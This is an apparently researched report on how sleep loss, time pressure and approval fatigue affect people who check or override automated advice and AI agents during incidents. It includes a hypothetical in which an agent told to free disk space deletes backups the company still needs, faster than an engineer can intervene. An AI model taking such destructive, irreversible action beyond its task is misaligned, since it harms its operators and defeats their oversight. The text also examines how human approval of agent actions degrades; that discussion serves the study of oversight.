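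The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the aided blocks in the second session, after 36 correct ones over the two sessions. Seven of the 16 students who were in their day session followed it, compared with one of the 16 who were in their night session. The type of aid made no difference.

The daytime errors came from incomplete checks. The nine students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. The seven who followed it had opened 61.5 per cent of them on average, and had been checking less and less as the session went on.

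The difference between 7 of 16 students making the error by day and 1 of 16 at night is striking, but the groups were small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 0.04 for a difference at least this large if the time of day had no effect. That probability would have been 0.11 if one more student had made the error at night, or 0.08 if one fewer had made it by day. The two groups also did their sessions in a different order. The students who met the wrong diagnosis by day had first used the aid while exhausted, which might have affected their habits. The evidence that people checked more readings at night is stronger, because it compares each of the 32 students' own day and night sessions.

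### What the extra care cost

By day, the students responded faster to the flashing icon with the aid than without it. At night, their responses grew slower as the session went on, even with the aid. They logged carbon dioxide levels just as well at night as by day, but rated their effort and workload higher.

The more automated aid protected performance on the main task at night, but only while students were using it. Students who used it found faults as quickly at night as by day, while students whose aid only named the fault were slower at night in the first aided block. In the last block, when everyone worked by hand again, students who had used the more automated aid took considerably longer to find faults at night than by day, and the other group did not.

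This drop in performance on return to manual control matters for anyone who might lose an agent halfway through an incident, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on checking. Only 16 people used each aid, and the effect on the time taken to find faults was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). The effect on keeping the oxygen level in range was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

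### Protecting the main task

The Berlin researchers explain their results with the psychologist Hockey's theory of compensatory control, which holds that tired or stressed people put more effort into their most important goals and let performance on the others decline. A test of the main task alone would then show little harm, while side tasks would suffer and people would feel they were working harder. The slower clicks and higher ratings of effort fit this theory.

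The theory doesn't predict whether tired people will check an aid more or less, and before the experiment the researchers thought either was possible. In earlier experiments, people who went a night without sleep kept up their performance at diagnosing faults but gathered information in less demanding ways, so tired students might have saved effort by accepting the aid's diagnosis.

The prediction depends on how highly a person ranks checking among her goals. The students evidently treated checking as part of getting the diagnosis right, so they kept doing it when tired. An on-call engineer's main goal is to restore the service, and she may treat the agent's evidence as something to read if she has time. If so, the same theory predicts that she would check less as she got more tired.

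The researchers also suggest that sleep loss makes people less willing to take risks, and that the students may have kept busy to stay awake. Checking to stay awake requires spare capacity, and the researchers note that their result may hold only when the overall workload is fairly low. It may therefore not apply to an engineer in the middle of an incident, who has little capacity to spare.

### Would the result hold on call?

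The experiment differed from on-call work in four ways, most of which probably made the tired students look safer than a tired engineer would be.

The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. The warning applied to both sessions, so it can't by itself explain the difference between day and night. But because of it, the tired students knew to put their extra effort into checking the aid. A tired engineer whose team rarely talks about the agent's mistakes may put hers into something else.

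An alarm marked every fault, so the students did not have to notice faults themselves. This is fairly realistic for an on-call engineer, who gets paged about a fault, but not for a control-room operator, who may have to spot a drifting measurement that has set off no alarm. The experiment tested only commission errors, so the good result at night is not evidence that tired people make fewer omission errors.

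A thorough check also took the students only a few clicks and about 20 seconds, on a screen they knew well, and being more careful added about three seconds per fault. An engineer may have to search several log systems for many minutes, and a tired person has more reason to skip a check that takes that long. The Kiro team's tickets are closer to the experiment because they link to the queries.

Finally, none of the students had just woken up. They had felt themselves getting sleepier for hours, so they knew they needed to compensate. An engineer with sleep inertia may not realise how impaired she is. The result therefore applies much more to an operator on shift than to an engineer woken at home. It is also unclear whether the engineer would rely on automation too much or too little. The first officer on the Air Canada flight overrode a correctly working autopilot a minute after waking.

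On the other hand, the students were novices, and a wrong repair harmed nobody. An engineer who has to explain an outage to her colleagues might be more careful than the students were, at any hour.

### Five in the morning after a night's sleep

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested the effect of time of day without depriving people of a night's sleep. NASA funded the work, which was partly about astronauts who may have to cope with failed automation on long missions. In the same life-support simulator, 49 people were tested, some at 5 a.m. and the others at 5 p.m. The aid was right at first, but then it gave a wrong diagnosis and wrong instructions for managing the fault. People handled the last fault without the aid.

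Here too, people checked more during the circadian low. The 5 a.m. group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group when nothing was wrong. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, the 5 a.m. group took more steps to confirm it than they had for a correct one, but the 5 p.m. group did not. This contrast between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.08).

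After the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, only 17 per cent of the repairs people ordered were correct, and the 5 a.m. group did no better than the 5 p.m. group despite its extra steps. Clegg and colleagues write that the early group's engagement served them well in diagnosis, but this is true only of how thoroughly they checked. For the last fault, when people had no aid, 66 per cent of repairs were correct. This suggests that the wrong advice was worse than none, although people also had more experience by then.

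Checking worked in the Berlin experiment but failed in the American one, probably because the Berlin students had more training. They had practised for four hours and passed a test, and they identified more than 90% of faults by hand. Participants in the American experiment had 30 to 40 minutes of instruction and a five-minute practice run. They could open the right readings without knowing what the numbers meant. An engineer who checks an agent's diagnosis of another team's database may have the same problem, and checking more carefully will not make up for the knowledge she lacks.

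The participants also did a second experiment, with four tasks at once. On most measures they performed as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m., but they noticed a red light 85 per cent of the time in the afternoon and 64 per cent in the early morning. The drop appeared only when another task, keeping a marker on its target, was at its hardest. With so many comparisons, one significant result could be due to chance, but compensatory control predicts that people will neglect tasks like watching for the light, which participants in earlier research had found boring and unimportant. Many control-room indicators are similar for most of the night.

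### Naval operators and their confidence

The best recent evidence comes from *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), a study of 36 military professionals trained to find threats on the seabed in sonar images. They did the task at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, without sleep or caffeine in between. In three of the four sessions, including both late ones, software circled possible targets. Like the systems in actual use, it missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. The operators accepted or rejected each circle and rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5.

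| | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Confidence in false alarms (1–5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cueing (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

Operators who had been awake for 24 hours showed no sign of following the software's mistakes more often than when they were rested. The data can't distinguish a slight decrease from no change. The operators also finished faster when tired, in 73 minutes instead of 103.

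The operators did get worse at judging their own performance. The match in the table is the chance that an operator was more confident about a randomly chosen correct detection than about a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 would mean that confidence didn't help tell the two apart. The match fell from 0.75 to 0.70 by the next morning because the operators became more confident about their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections stayed the same.

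The change is small, but the ability matters for override. Whether an engineer accepts the agent's proposal, rejects it or wakes a colleague depends on how sure she is. If fatigue makes her surer of her mistakes, she will ask for help less often when she needs it. This wouldn't show in her performance on routine incidents.

The experiment can't show that the software protected the operators from fatigue, because they never worked without it while tired. Smith and colleagues think experience is a more likely reason that performance held up, since operators in an earlier study of theirs kept up their performance overnight without software. The operators also became more practiced as they grew more tired from one session to the next. Their trust in the software may have fallen because they were exhausted, or because they had by then spent hours looking at its errors.

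### Watching without much to do

Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, in *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, put 60 people in a driving simulator. Half had slept less than five hours on average and drove in the evening, while the others had slept normally and drove by day. In each group, half drove by hand and half supervised a car that drove itself. Trained raters judged the participants' sleepiness from their faces.

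Half of the short sleepers in automated cars were moderately fatigued after 25 minutes, while those who drove by hand took about 40 minutes to reach that point. Rested drivers in automated cars became moderately fatigued after about 35 minutes, while rested drivers who drove by hand showed only light fatigue. Some people in the automated cars fell asleep.

When the car signaled them to take over, the drivers who had slept less took 3.2 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for the rested drivers. The difference was marginally significant and may understate the effect of sleepiness, because the rested drivers had by then been supervising the car for about an hour and many were drowsy too.

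These drivers had nothing to check until the car signaled that it needed help. The Berlin students had a fault to diagnose every few minutes, which may have kept them alert. A control-room operator on a quiet night is more like the drivers. He could check every recommendation carefully and still be half asleep when a fault develops that triggers no recommendation.

Desmond, Hancock and Monette (1998), in *Fatigue and Automation-Induced Impairments in Simulated Driving Performance*, found that drivers recovered less well from a failure of the automation than from a disturbance while driving by hand. They suggest that tired people can still summon effort but don't summon enough when a task seems easy. If so, fatigue does more harm during the uneventful hours before a demanding incident than during the incident itself. This account emphasises how difficult a task seems, whereas compensatory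 control emphasises how important it seems. The two therefore lead to different advice for a task that is important but easy, such as watching a stable power grid.

Tired people may also be more willing to hand work over to automation. In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012) let drivers choose whether to switch on full automation. Drivers who were already tired were more likely to switch it on, and doing so did not relieve their fatigue. This is the clearest support for the common belief that tired people rely on automation more, but it concerns delegation, and someone who gladly delegates a task may still check the results carefully. At night, an engineer who can either approve each step or let the agent act alone might well let it act alone, and she would then have fewer proposals to check.

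Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, found that, contrary to their expectation, tired people didn't accept more of a machine's recommendations. For two hours, 131 students supervised four simulated drones while software recommended answers to two image tasks. The recommendations were right 87 per cent of the time for some students and 60 per cent for the others. On the harder task, deciding whether to authorise a strike on tanks, the students accepted fewer recommendations as time went on. On the easier one, counting symbols on a map, there was no clear trend.

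The students tended to rely on the software too much at the start, accepting its recommendations more often than it was right, and too little by the end. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that judging the software's advice takes effort, so tired people save effort by ignoring it. The students were tired from two monotonous hours rather than lack of sleep, so the result may not apply to night work. But it shows that saving effort doesn't have to mean agreeing with the machine. For example, a tired engineer might close the agent's summary without reading it and go back to the dashboards she knows.

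### Advice that nobody can check

The strongest evidence that sleep loss makes people rely on advice comes from an experiment with human advisers. Häusser, Leder and colleagues, in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, asked 96 students to estimate the flight distance between pairs of European cities. About half had been awake for 24 hours. After each estimate, students saw one of two advisers' estimates and could revise their own. The students knew that one adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 people on this task and the other 52nd.

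The researchers measured how far the students moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

A student who first estimates 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent. The sleep-deprived students gave advice an average weight of 43 per cent, and the rested students 34 per cent. Most of the difference came from the mediocre adviser, whose advice the sleep-deprived students weighted at 34 per cent and the rested students at 22 per cent. For the good adviser, the weights were 53 and 47 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

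Relying more on advice is not the same as relying on it too much. The tired students' first estimates were off by about 52 per cent and the rested students' by about 46 per cent, so the tired students had more to gain. The mediocre adviser was off by 55 per cent. If a student's average error is *e*, the adviser's is *a*, and the two are independent, the best weight for the advice is roughly

*e*² ÷ (*e*² + *a*²).

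This gives about 47 per cent for the tired students and 41 per cent for the rested ones, so both groups gave even the mediocre adviser less weight than they should have. The tired students caught up with the rested ones when the adviser was good, and both groups ended with errors of about 23 per cent, but their extra reliance on the mediocre adviser brought no measurable benefit.

The Berlin students became more careful with a machine's advice at night, while the students in the distance experiment became more receptive to a person's. The most likely reason is that the Berlin students could look up the answer. Those in the distance experiment could not, so a student who doubted their own estimate could only move towards the adviser's. The two experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, tired people who doubt themselves will check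 advice if they can do so easily, and otherwise defer to it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether sleep-deprived people rely more on advice from an AI system, or to have tested on-call staff who have just been woken. The findings from Berlin suggest that a tired engineer who knows the system well and can open the evidence with one click may check an agent's diagnosis at least as carefully as she would when rested. If the agent gives her only a confidently worded paragraph about a service she has never worked on, her situation is closer to that of the students who were guessing distances, except that she won't have a rank out of 100 to help her judge the advice.

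## How does time pressure change the way people handle automated advice?

An override that comes too late fails, however good the judgement behind it. Before an on-call engineer can limit the harm, a monitoring rule must detect the problem and a page must reach her. She must then wake up and log in, work out what is happening and decide what to do, and her action must take effect. If the harm takes time *H*, the override works only when

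detection + paging + waking and logging in + orientation + decision + effect < *H*.

### A budget of 24 minutes

Suppose that at 03:00 an AI agent told to free disk space starts deleting backups that the company still needs. It will finish in 6 minutes. The table gives invented but plausible times for each step of the override and shows how an AI agent can change them.

| Step | Minutes | With an AI agent |
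|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | Shorter if the agent notices small deviations |
| Paging, until she answers | 5 | Longer if the agent investigates first |
| Waking and logging in | 4 | No change |
| Orientation | 8 | Shorter if its summary is right, longer if it is wrong or the agent has already made changes |
| Decision | 3 | Shorter if it proposes an action, longer if she checks the proposal |
| Effect | 2 | Shorter if the agent can carry out her decision |
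| Total | 24 | |

The agent would delete the last backup at 03:06, a minute before the engineer answered the page and 18 minutes before she stopped it. Automation has also shortened *H*, since a person deleting the same backups by hand might have needed an hour.

Better advice would not save the backups. Even if detecting the problem, getting oriented and deciding took no time, the other steps would take 11 minutes. Google expects its on-call engineers to be available to work on production systems within minutes, which is too slow here. A control-room operator doesn't have to answer a page, but even one who needed only a minute to get oriented and a minute to decide would take 6 minutes in all, stopping the agent just as it finished. Only a limit set in advance, such as a cap on deletions, would take effect in time.

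Delay does less damage in most outages, because the harm builds up gradually. A broken checkout page loses money every minute, so a repair after 24 minutes is still worth making. At the $800 a minute used earlier, cutting the total to 16 minutes would save $6,400. In such cases, an agent that investigates before paging an engineer can be worthwhile. Google's two-minute alert investigation saves time overall if its findings spare the engineer more than two minutes of getting oriented.

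An engineer in a hurry can save time only on orientation and decision, because she can't make the page arrive sooner or the rollback run faster. Those two steps take 11 of the 24 minutes and include all of her checking. They also come soon after waking, when sleep inertia may still be slowing her down.

### Experiments with a clock

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of a diagnostic aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People in a hurry depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when it was not. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might get people to use a very reliable aid they would otherwise ignore.

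Relying more on advice under pressure isn't always a mistake. In the earlier example, a five-minute check cost $4,000. If the outage cost ten times as much per minute, the same check would cost $40,000, and an engineer could sensibly skip it in many cases where she should have made it at the lower cost. But she can judge when to skip it only if she knows how reliable the agent is on similar incidents, which its overall record may not show.

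*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested AI advice with puzzles in which people followed a list of rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. Some participants saw the recommendation straight away, while others had to give their own answer first and could then change it. The time pressure came from a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. When the puzzle timer ran out, its numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened.

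In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers. The table leaves out a fourth group, who saw a mixture of the three set-ups. Accuracy includes half marks for an inferior medicine, and overreliance is how often people gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or inferior.

| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
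|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first became much more likely to copy its mistakes. Their accuracy barely fell, though, because the AI was usually right, while people without AI did far worse when timed. Taking the advice away from a hurried engineer could therefore do more harm than her overreliance on it.

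The first experiment found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure when its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. This may be because people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly in the next block, after the timer was gone. If engineers behave similarly, habits from urgent incidents could carry over to incidents where they have time to check.

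Some people also copied the AI's mistakes more than others throughout the session. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants who relied on the AI most scored about 55 per cent when they saw its advice first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. Answering first took these participants longer, and it gave the other half no clear benefit.

The earlier participants were members of the public solving puzzles with all the information on one screen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

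The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points under the countdown. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample is above or below 25 per cent, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. When the experts sided with the AI against their earlier estimates, they corrected 29 wrong judgements about that threshold but changed 38 right ones to wrong.

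The 38 spoiled judgements made up about 7 per cent of all the assisted estimates. Nineteen came under time pressure and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make these mistakes more common. It seemed to make them larger, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, although there were too few cases to be sure. Some of the experts might also have changed their minds after two weeks even without the AI's help.

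There is stronger evidence that the experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), their average reliance rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one (*p* = 0.017). More experienced experts relied on it less.

An earlier experiment with pathology experts, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), suggests one way this happens. Time pressure weakened the usual tendency to give more weight to advice close to one's own estimate, while reliance on the AI appeared to rise. An engineer should stop and check a recommendation that contradicts what she expected, but she may be less likely to do so when she is in a hurry.

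### When pressure makes people ignore the aid

Time pressure can also make people rely less on automated advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) asked people for an initial answer, showed them an AI's suggestion and then let them revise their answer. They varied the time for each phase separately. People followed the AI less when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of shortening the first phase depended on the task.

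One explanation for both results is that considering a second opinion takes time, so people in a hurry stay with the answer they already have. They take the AI's recommendation if it is on the screen from the start and ignore it if they have already made up their minds. This fits most of the findings. However, in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people who answered first also copied slightly more of the AI's mistakes under the timer, though the timer covered both phases.

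An engineer who opens a ticket with the agent's conclusion at the top sees the advice before forming a judgment. An operator who is halfway through his own repair when a suggestion appears has already formed one, and may dismiss the suggestion even if it is right. Where and when a team shows advice therefore affects how people use it, particularly during an urgent incident.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

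Time pressure matters more if bad advice does a lot of damage. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University measured the damage in an experiment with over 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, which they published in June 2025. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Participants reviewed ten real past cases from intensive care and rated their concern about each patient. They worked under four conditions:

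- no AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's record
- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that participants could also see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in every condition. Ratings ran from 0 to 10, and a good judge would give high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

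Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with the most correct predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages measure the change in participants' concern relative to the difference they saw between emergency and non-emergency patients without AI, not the number of mistakes.

Suppose that without AI, participants give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and stable patients 4, a difference of 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowers an emergency patient's rating by 3 points, performance is 100 per cent worse, and the participant is no more worried about that patient than about a typical stable one. If performance is 120 per cent worse, the rating falls by 3.6 points to 3.4, below that of a typical stable patient. The best predictions would move ratings by 1.6 to 2 points in the right direction.

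Misleading predictions therefore did more harm than correct ones did good, with a loss of 108 per cent against a gain of 60 per cent at the middle of each range. If every prediction were either correct or misleading, the AI would improve the average only when more than 64 per cent were correct (108 ÷ 168). An operations agent that is right 87 per cent of the time would easily exceed that threshold, but the average is a poor measure of safety if the few failures are catastrophic.

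The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own. When it gave misleading predictions for these routine cases, participants consistently got them wrong, so a lack of skill alone doesn't explain their errors. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the prediction changed how people thought about the patient. They don't attribute the errors to laziness or to a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the AI.

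Adding annotations that showed the evidence alongside the prediction made no significant difference, even when the data contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says it "swept everything else away". Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) also reports that explanations did not consistently offset the harm of poor predictions.

Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so people gained less from good AI and lost less from bad AI. For an on-call engineer, the equivalent is an agent that highlights the graphs and log entries worth reading but doesn't suggest a cause. She would probably be slower when the agent was right. That delay matters during an outage, but it may be worth accepting for the sake of the unusual incidents in which the agent is most likely to be wrong.

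The study varied what people saw, not how long they had, so it can't show that time pressure would have made things worse. Its participants were also mostly students. But if hurried people give more weight to predictions, as the pathology experts did, both the gains from good predictions and the losses from bad ones should grow.

### How engineers decide during an outage

A real outage differs from these experiments because the problem changes while people work on it. Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026), a blog post about incident response, points out that systems are almost never fully down but degrade, sometimes quickly. The current state of the service determines which interventions engineers are willing to try. An engineer might refuse a risky failover at 03:15 and accept it at 03:20 because twice as many customers are affected by then. Nobody understands the whole system,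 because different teams own its parts.

*Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015), a master's thesis at Lund University, examined how engineers cope with this by reconstructing an outage at Etsy, an online marketplace, on 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season. According to a blog summary, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), the team responsible for the personalised homepage gathered at 1 p.m. for a talk about it. Six minutes later, reports came in that the feature had stopped working.

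Allspaw identified three rules of thumb in the engineers' search for the cause. They looked first for a recent change that might explain the problem. When they found none, they widened the search to anything else that could have contributed. To choose between explanations, they turned to those that came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a memorable or recent incident.

These are sensible ways to save time, since recent changes do cause many outages, but they also make some wrong advice particularly convincing. In the invented incident at the online shop, the agent named a release from 02:40 as the cause, which is where a hurried engineer would have looked first. She could easily have taken its answer as confirmation of her own suspicion, although both rested on the same rule of thumb. An agent that finds a similar past incident can mislead her in the same way.

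One outage at one company can't show how common these habits are. The Etsy team was also working in the middle of the day, with colleagues in the same room who could suggest other explanations. An engineer alone at night has fewer people to challenge her first idea, and the agent may be her only other source of ideas.

### Efficiency and thoroughness

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the underlying problem the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People and organisations have limited time and effort, and what they spend on preparing an action they can't spend on carrying it out. They need some of both but can't maximise both at once. In the conference talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed, who manages incident operations at the financial company Chime, applies the idea to AI in incidents.

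Reed argues that when an incident begins, somebody has already bet on efficiency and lost. For example, a company may have released a change after a brief test that missed a fault. An engineer who now hopes that AI will solve the problem quickly is making the same kind of bet.

The argument is too strong if taken literally. One failed shortcut doesn't in itself make the next one riskier, and speed matters most during an outage. But an incident is also evidence that the usual shortcuts did not work on this problem, so an agent is more likely to misjudge it too.

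One of Reed's examples shows how a shortcut can prolong an incident. A team was moving a service from the programming language Java to Go, and the new version lacked the code for an unusual case. During the resulting incident, the engineers asked an AI to translate the missing code because they did not know Go. For the same reason, they had trouble reviewing what it wrote, and they forgot to ask for tests. The new code caused a second incident, and Reed estimates that the first lasted two to three times as long as it otherwise would have, though he admits he can't prove this. He collected his stories from other people in the field, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

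A Go expert could have checked the code, and Reed thinks the person coordinating the response would have found one if the team had mentioned that it was using AI. Taking a few minutes to find a reviewer might have saved days. The engineers lacked knowledge more than time, and the AI let them deploy code without gaining that knowledge.

Reed proposes using AI in incidents to save time, which people can then use to be more thorough. From the nurse study he concludes that AI is more useful for gathering data and directing attention than for making recommendations. He also advises teams to practise ways of gaining time, including slowing the automation down. This increases *H* in the time budget instead of cutting the engineer's thinking time. If she can pause the agent that is deleting backups, she can take eight minutes to understand the situation without losing anything more.

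### Approval fatigue

Agents that ask permission for each step create a different kind of pressure, because each request delays work that the person wants finished. One request takes seconds to answer, but there may be dozens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

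*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. At the same rate, an agent that took 200 actions during an incident would ask the engineer for approval about 14 times. At 15 seconds per request, she would spend more than three minutes of her available time on approvals.

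Mitchell and colleagues explain the lapse in attention with the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking takes over when decisions are routine, and people don't easily switch back to slow thinking in the middle of a task. After thirty harmless requests, approving the next one seems obvious before the person has read it. The person is also trying to get something done with the agent while overseeing it. An engineer trying to restore a service at three in the morning sees approval as the quickest way to do it. The paper is a position paper based on other people's research, so it offers a plausible mechanism but no new measurements.

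Anthropic's own figures show that users of its coding agent rarely refuse permission requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. An approval rate can't show whether people review requests well, because most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Plans come up less often and describe the work as a whole, so people have more reason to read them. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

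In a more direct test from the same article, Anthropic had an outside research firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

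The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. They also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm anything of their own, so engineers responsible for a live service might well be more careful. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is good evidence of fatigue, but it may partly reflect differences between people, since testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

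Many users avoid approval requests altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". A company that asks for approval too often may therefore end up with less oversight than one that asks only about serious actions.

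These figures come from software development, mostly in ordinary working conditions, and there are no comparable published rates for engineers who have just been paged. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and these are the changes an on-call engineer has to approve. The testers missed a dangerous command that came in a stream of routine ones, so their poor results don't show that she would review high-stakes changes badly. If the agent asked her only about changes that could do serious harm, she might treat each request more like a plan.

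## Why is it hard to take over when automation fails?

An engineer who stops an agent, or whose agent fails to fix the problem, still has to repair the service. Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task by hand after automation fails or is switched off. People often perform worse after taking over than if they had done the task by hand all along, because relying on automation has left them with less practice and less up-to-date knowledge of the system.

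### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These usually include handling abnormal conditions, so the people considered unreliable are left with the hardest part of the job.

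People who oversee automation get less practice at manual control. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. This sense of timing fades without use. After years of watching the automation, a once-skilled operator may handle the process like a beginner and be unable to tell whether a fault in the plant or his own last action is causing the swings. An engineer who shifts traffic and sees errors rise can have the same doubt. Both take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

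To handle an unusual fault, people have to devise a new strategy, which requires knowing how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people gain this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, that they recall it easily only if they use it often, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The equivalent in software is an engineer who joined after her team started using an agent and has never traced a fault through the logs herself.

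People can quickly lose practice when automation takes over most of their work. In a hypothetical team, six engineers share 60 incidents a year, or ten each. If an agent starts resolving 54 of them, each engineer is left with an average of one a year, and that one will probably be harder than most of the nine she no longer sees.

Even a well-practised operator needs a current picture of the process. According to Bainbridge, this picture consists mainly of predictions and decisions the operator has already made from the readings, and it takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the previous section's time budget, a newly woken engineer had eight minutes to get oriented in a system that was already failing.

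Asking people only to watch the automation doesn't avoid these problems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone must notice if the alarm fails. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more into account, the operator cannot check those decisions as they are made and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

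Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Reed describes accidents in which an autopilot moved the rudder further and further to hold an aircraft straight despite a mechanical problem. Everything looked normal to the pilots until the autopilot reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft suddenly veered to one side. Similarly, an autoscaler can add servers to make up for a slow memory leak, which engineers may discover only when no more servers are available.

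Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most investment in training. She supported her argument with earlier studies and reported no experiment of her own, but researchers have since tested parts of it.

### What happens when automation fails in experiments

Much of this research concerns situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system (a program that gives specialist advice), which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people take in less when they watch decisions than when they make them. Gouraud and colleagues cite a similar result from air traffic control,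 where controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to test whether more automation makes recovery harder. A higher degree of automation was associated with better routine performance (an average correlation of +0.51 on a scale from −1 to +1) but worse manual performance after the automation failed (−0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Only nine of the experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and four of those showed no loss.

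The loss looked much steeper, at −0.90, when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information. If that result holds, it is a reason to prefer Google's L1, where the agent offers a hypothesis and the engineer decides what to do, over L2, where the engineer approves the agent's choice. But only two of the experiments behind this figure measured return-to-manual performance. Both used the Berlin life-support simulator, and in one the loss appeared only after a night awake.

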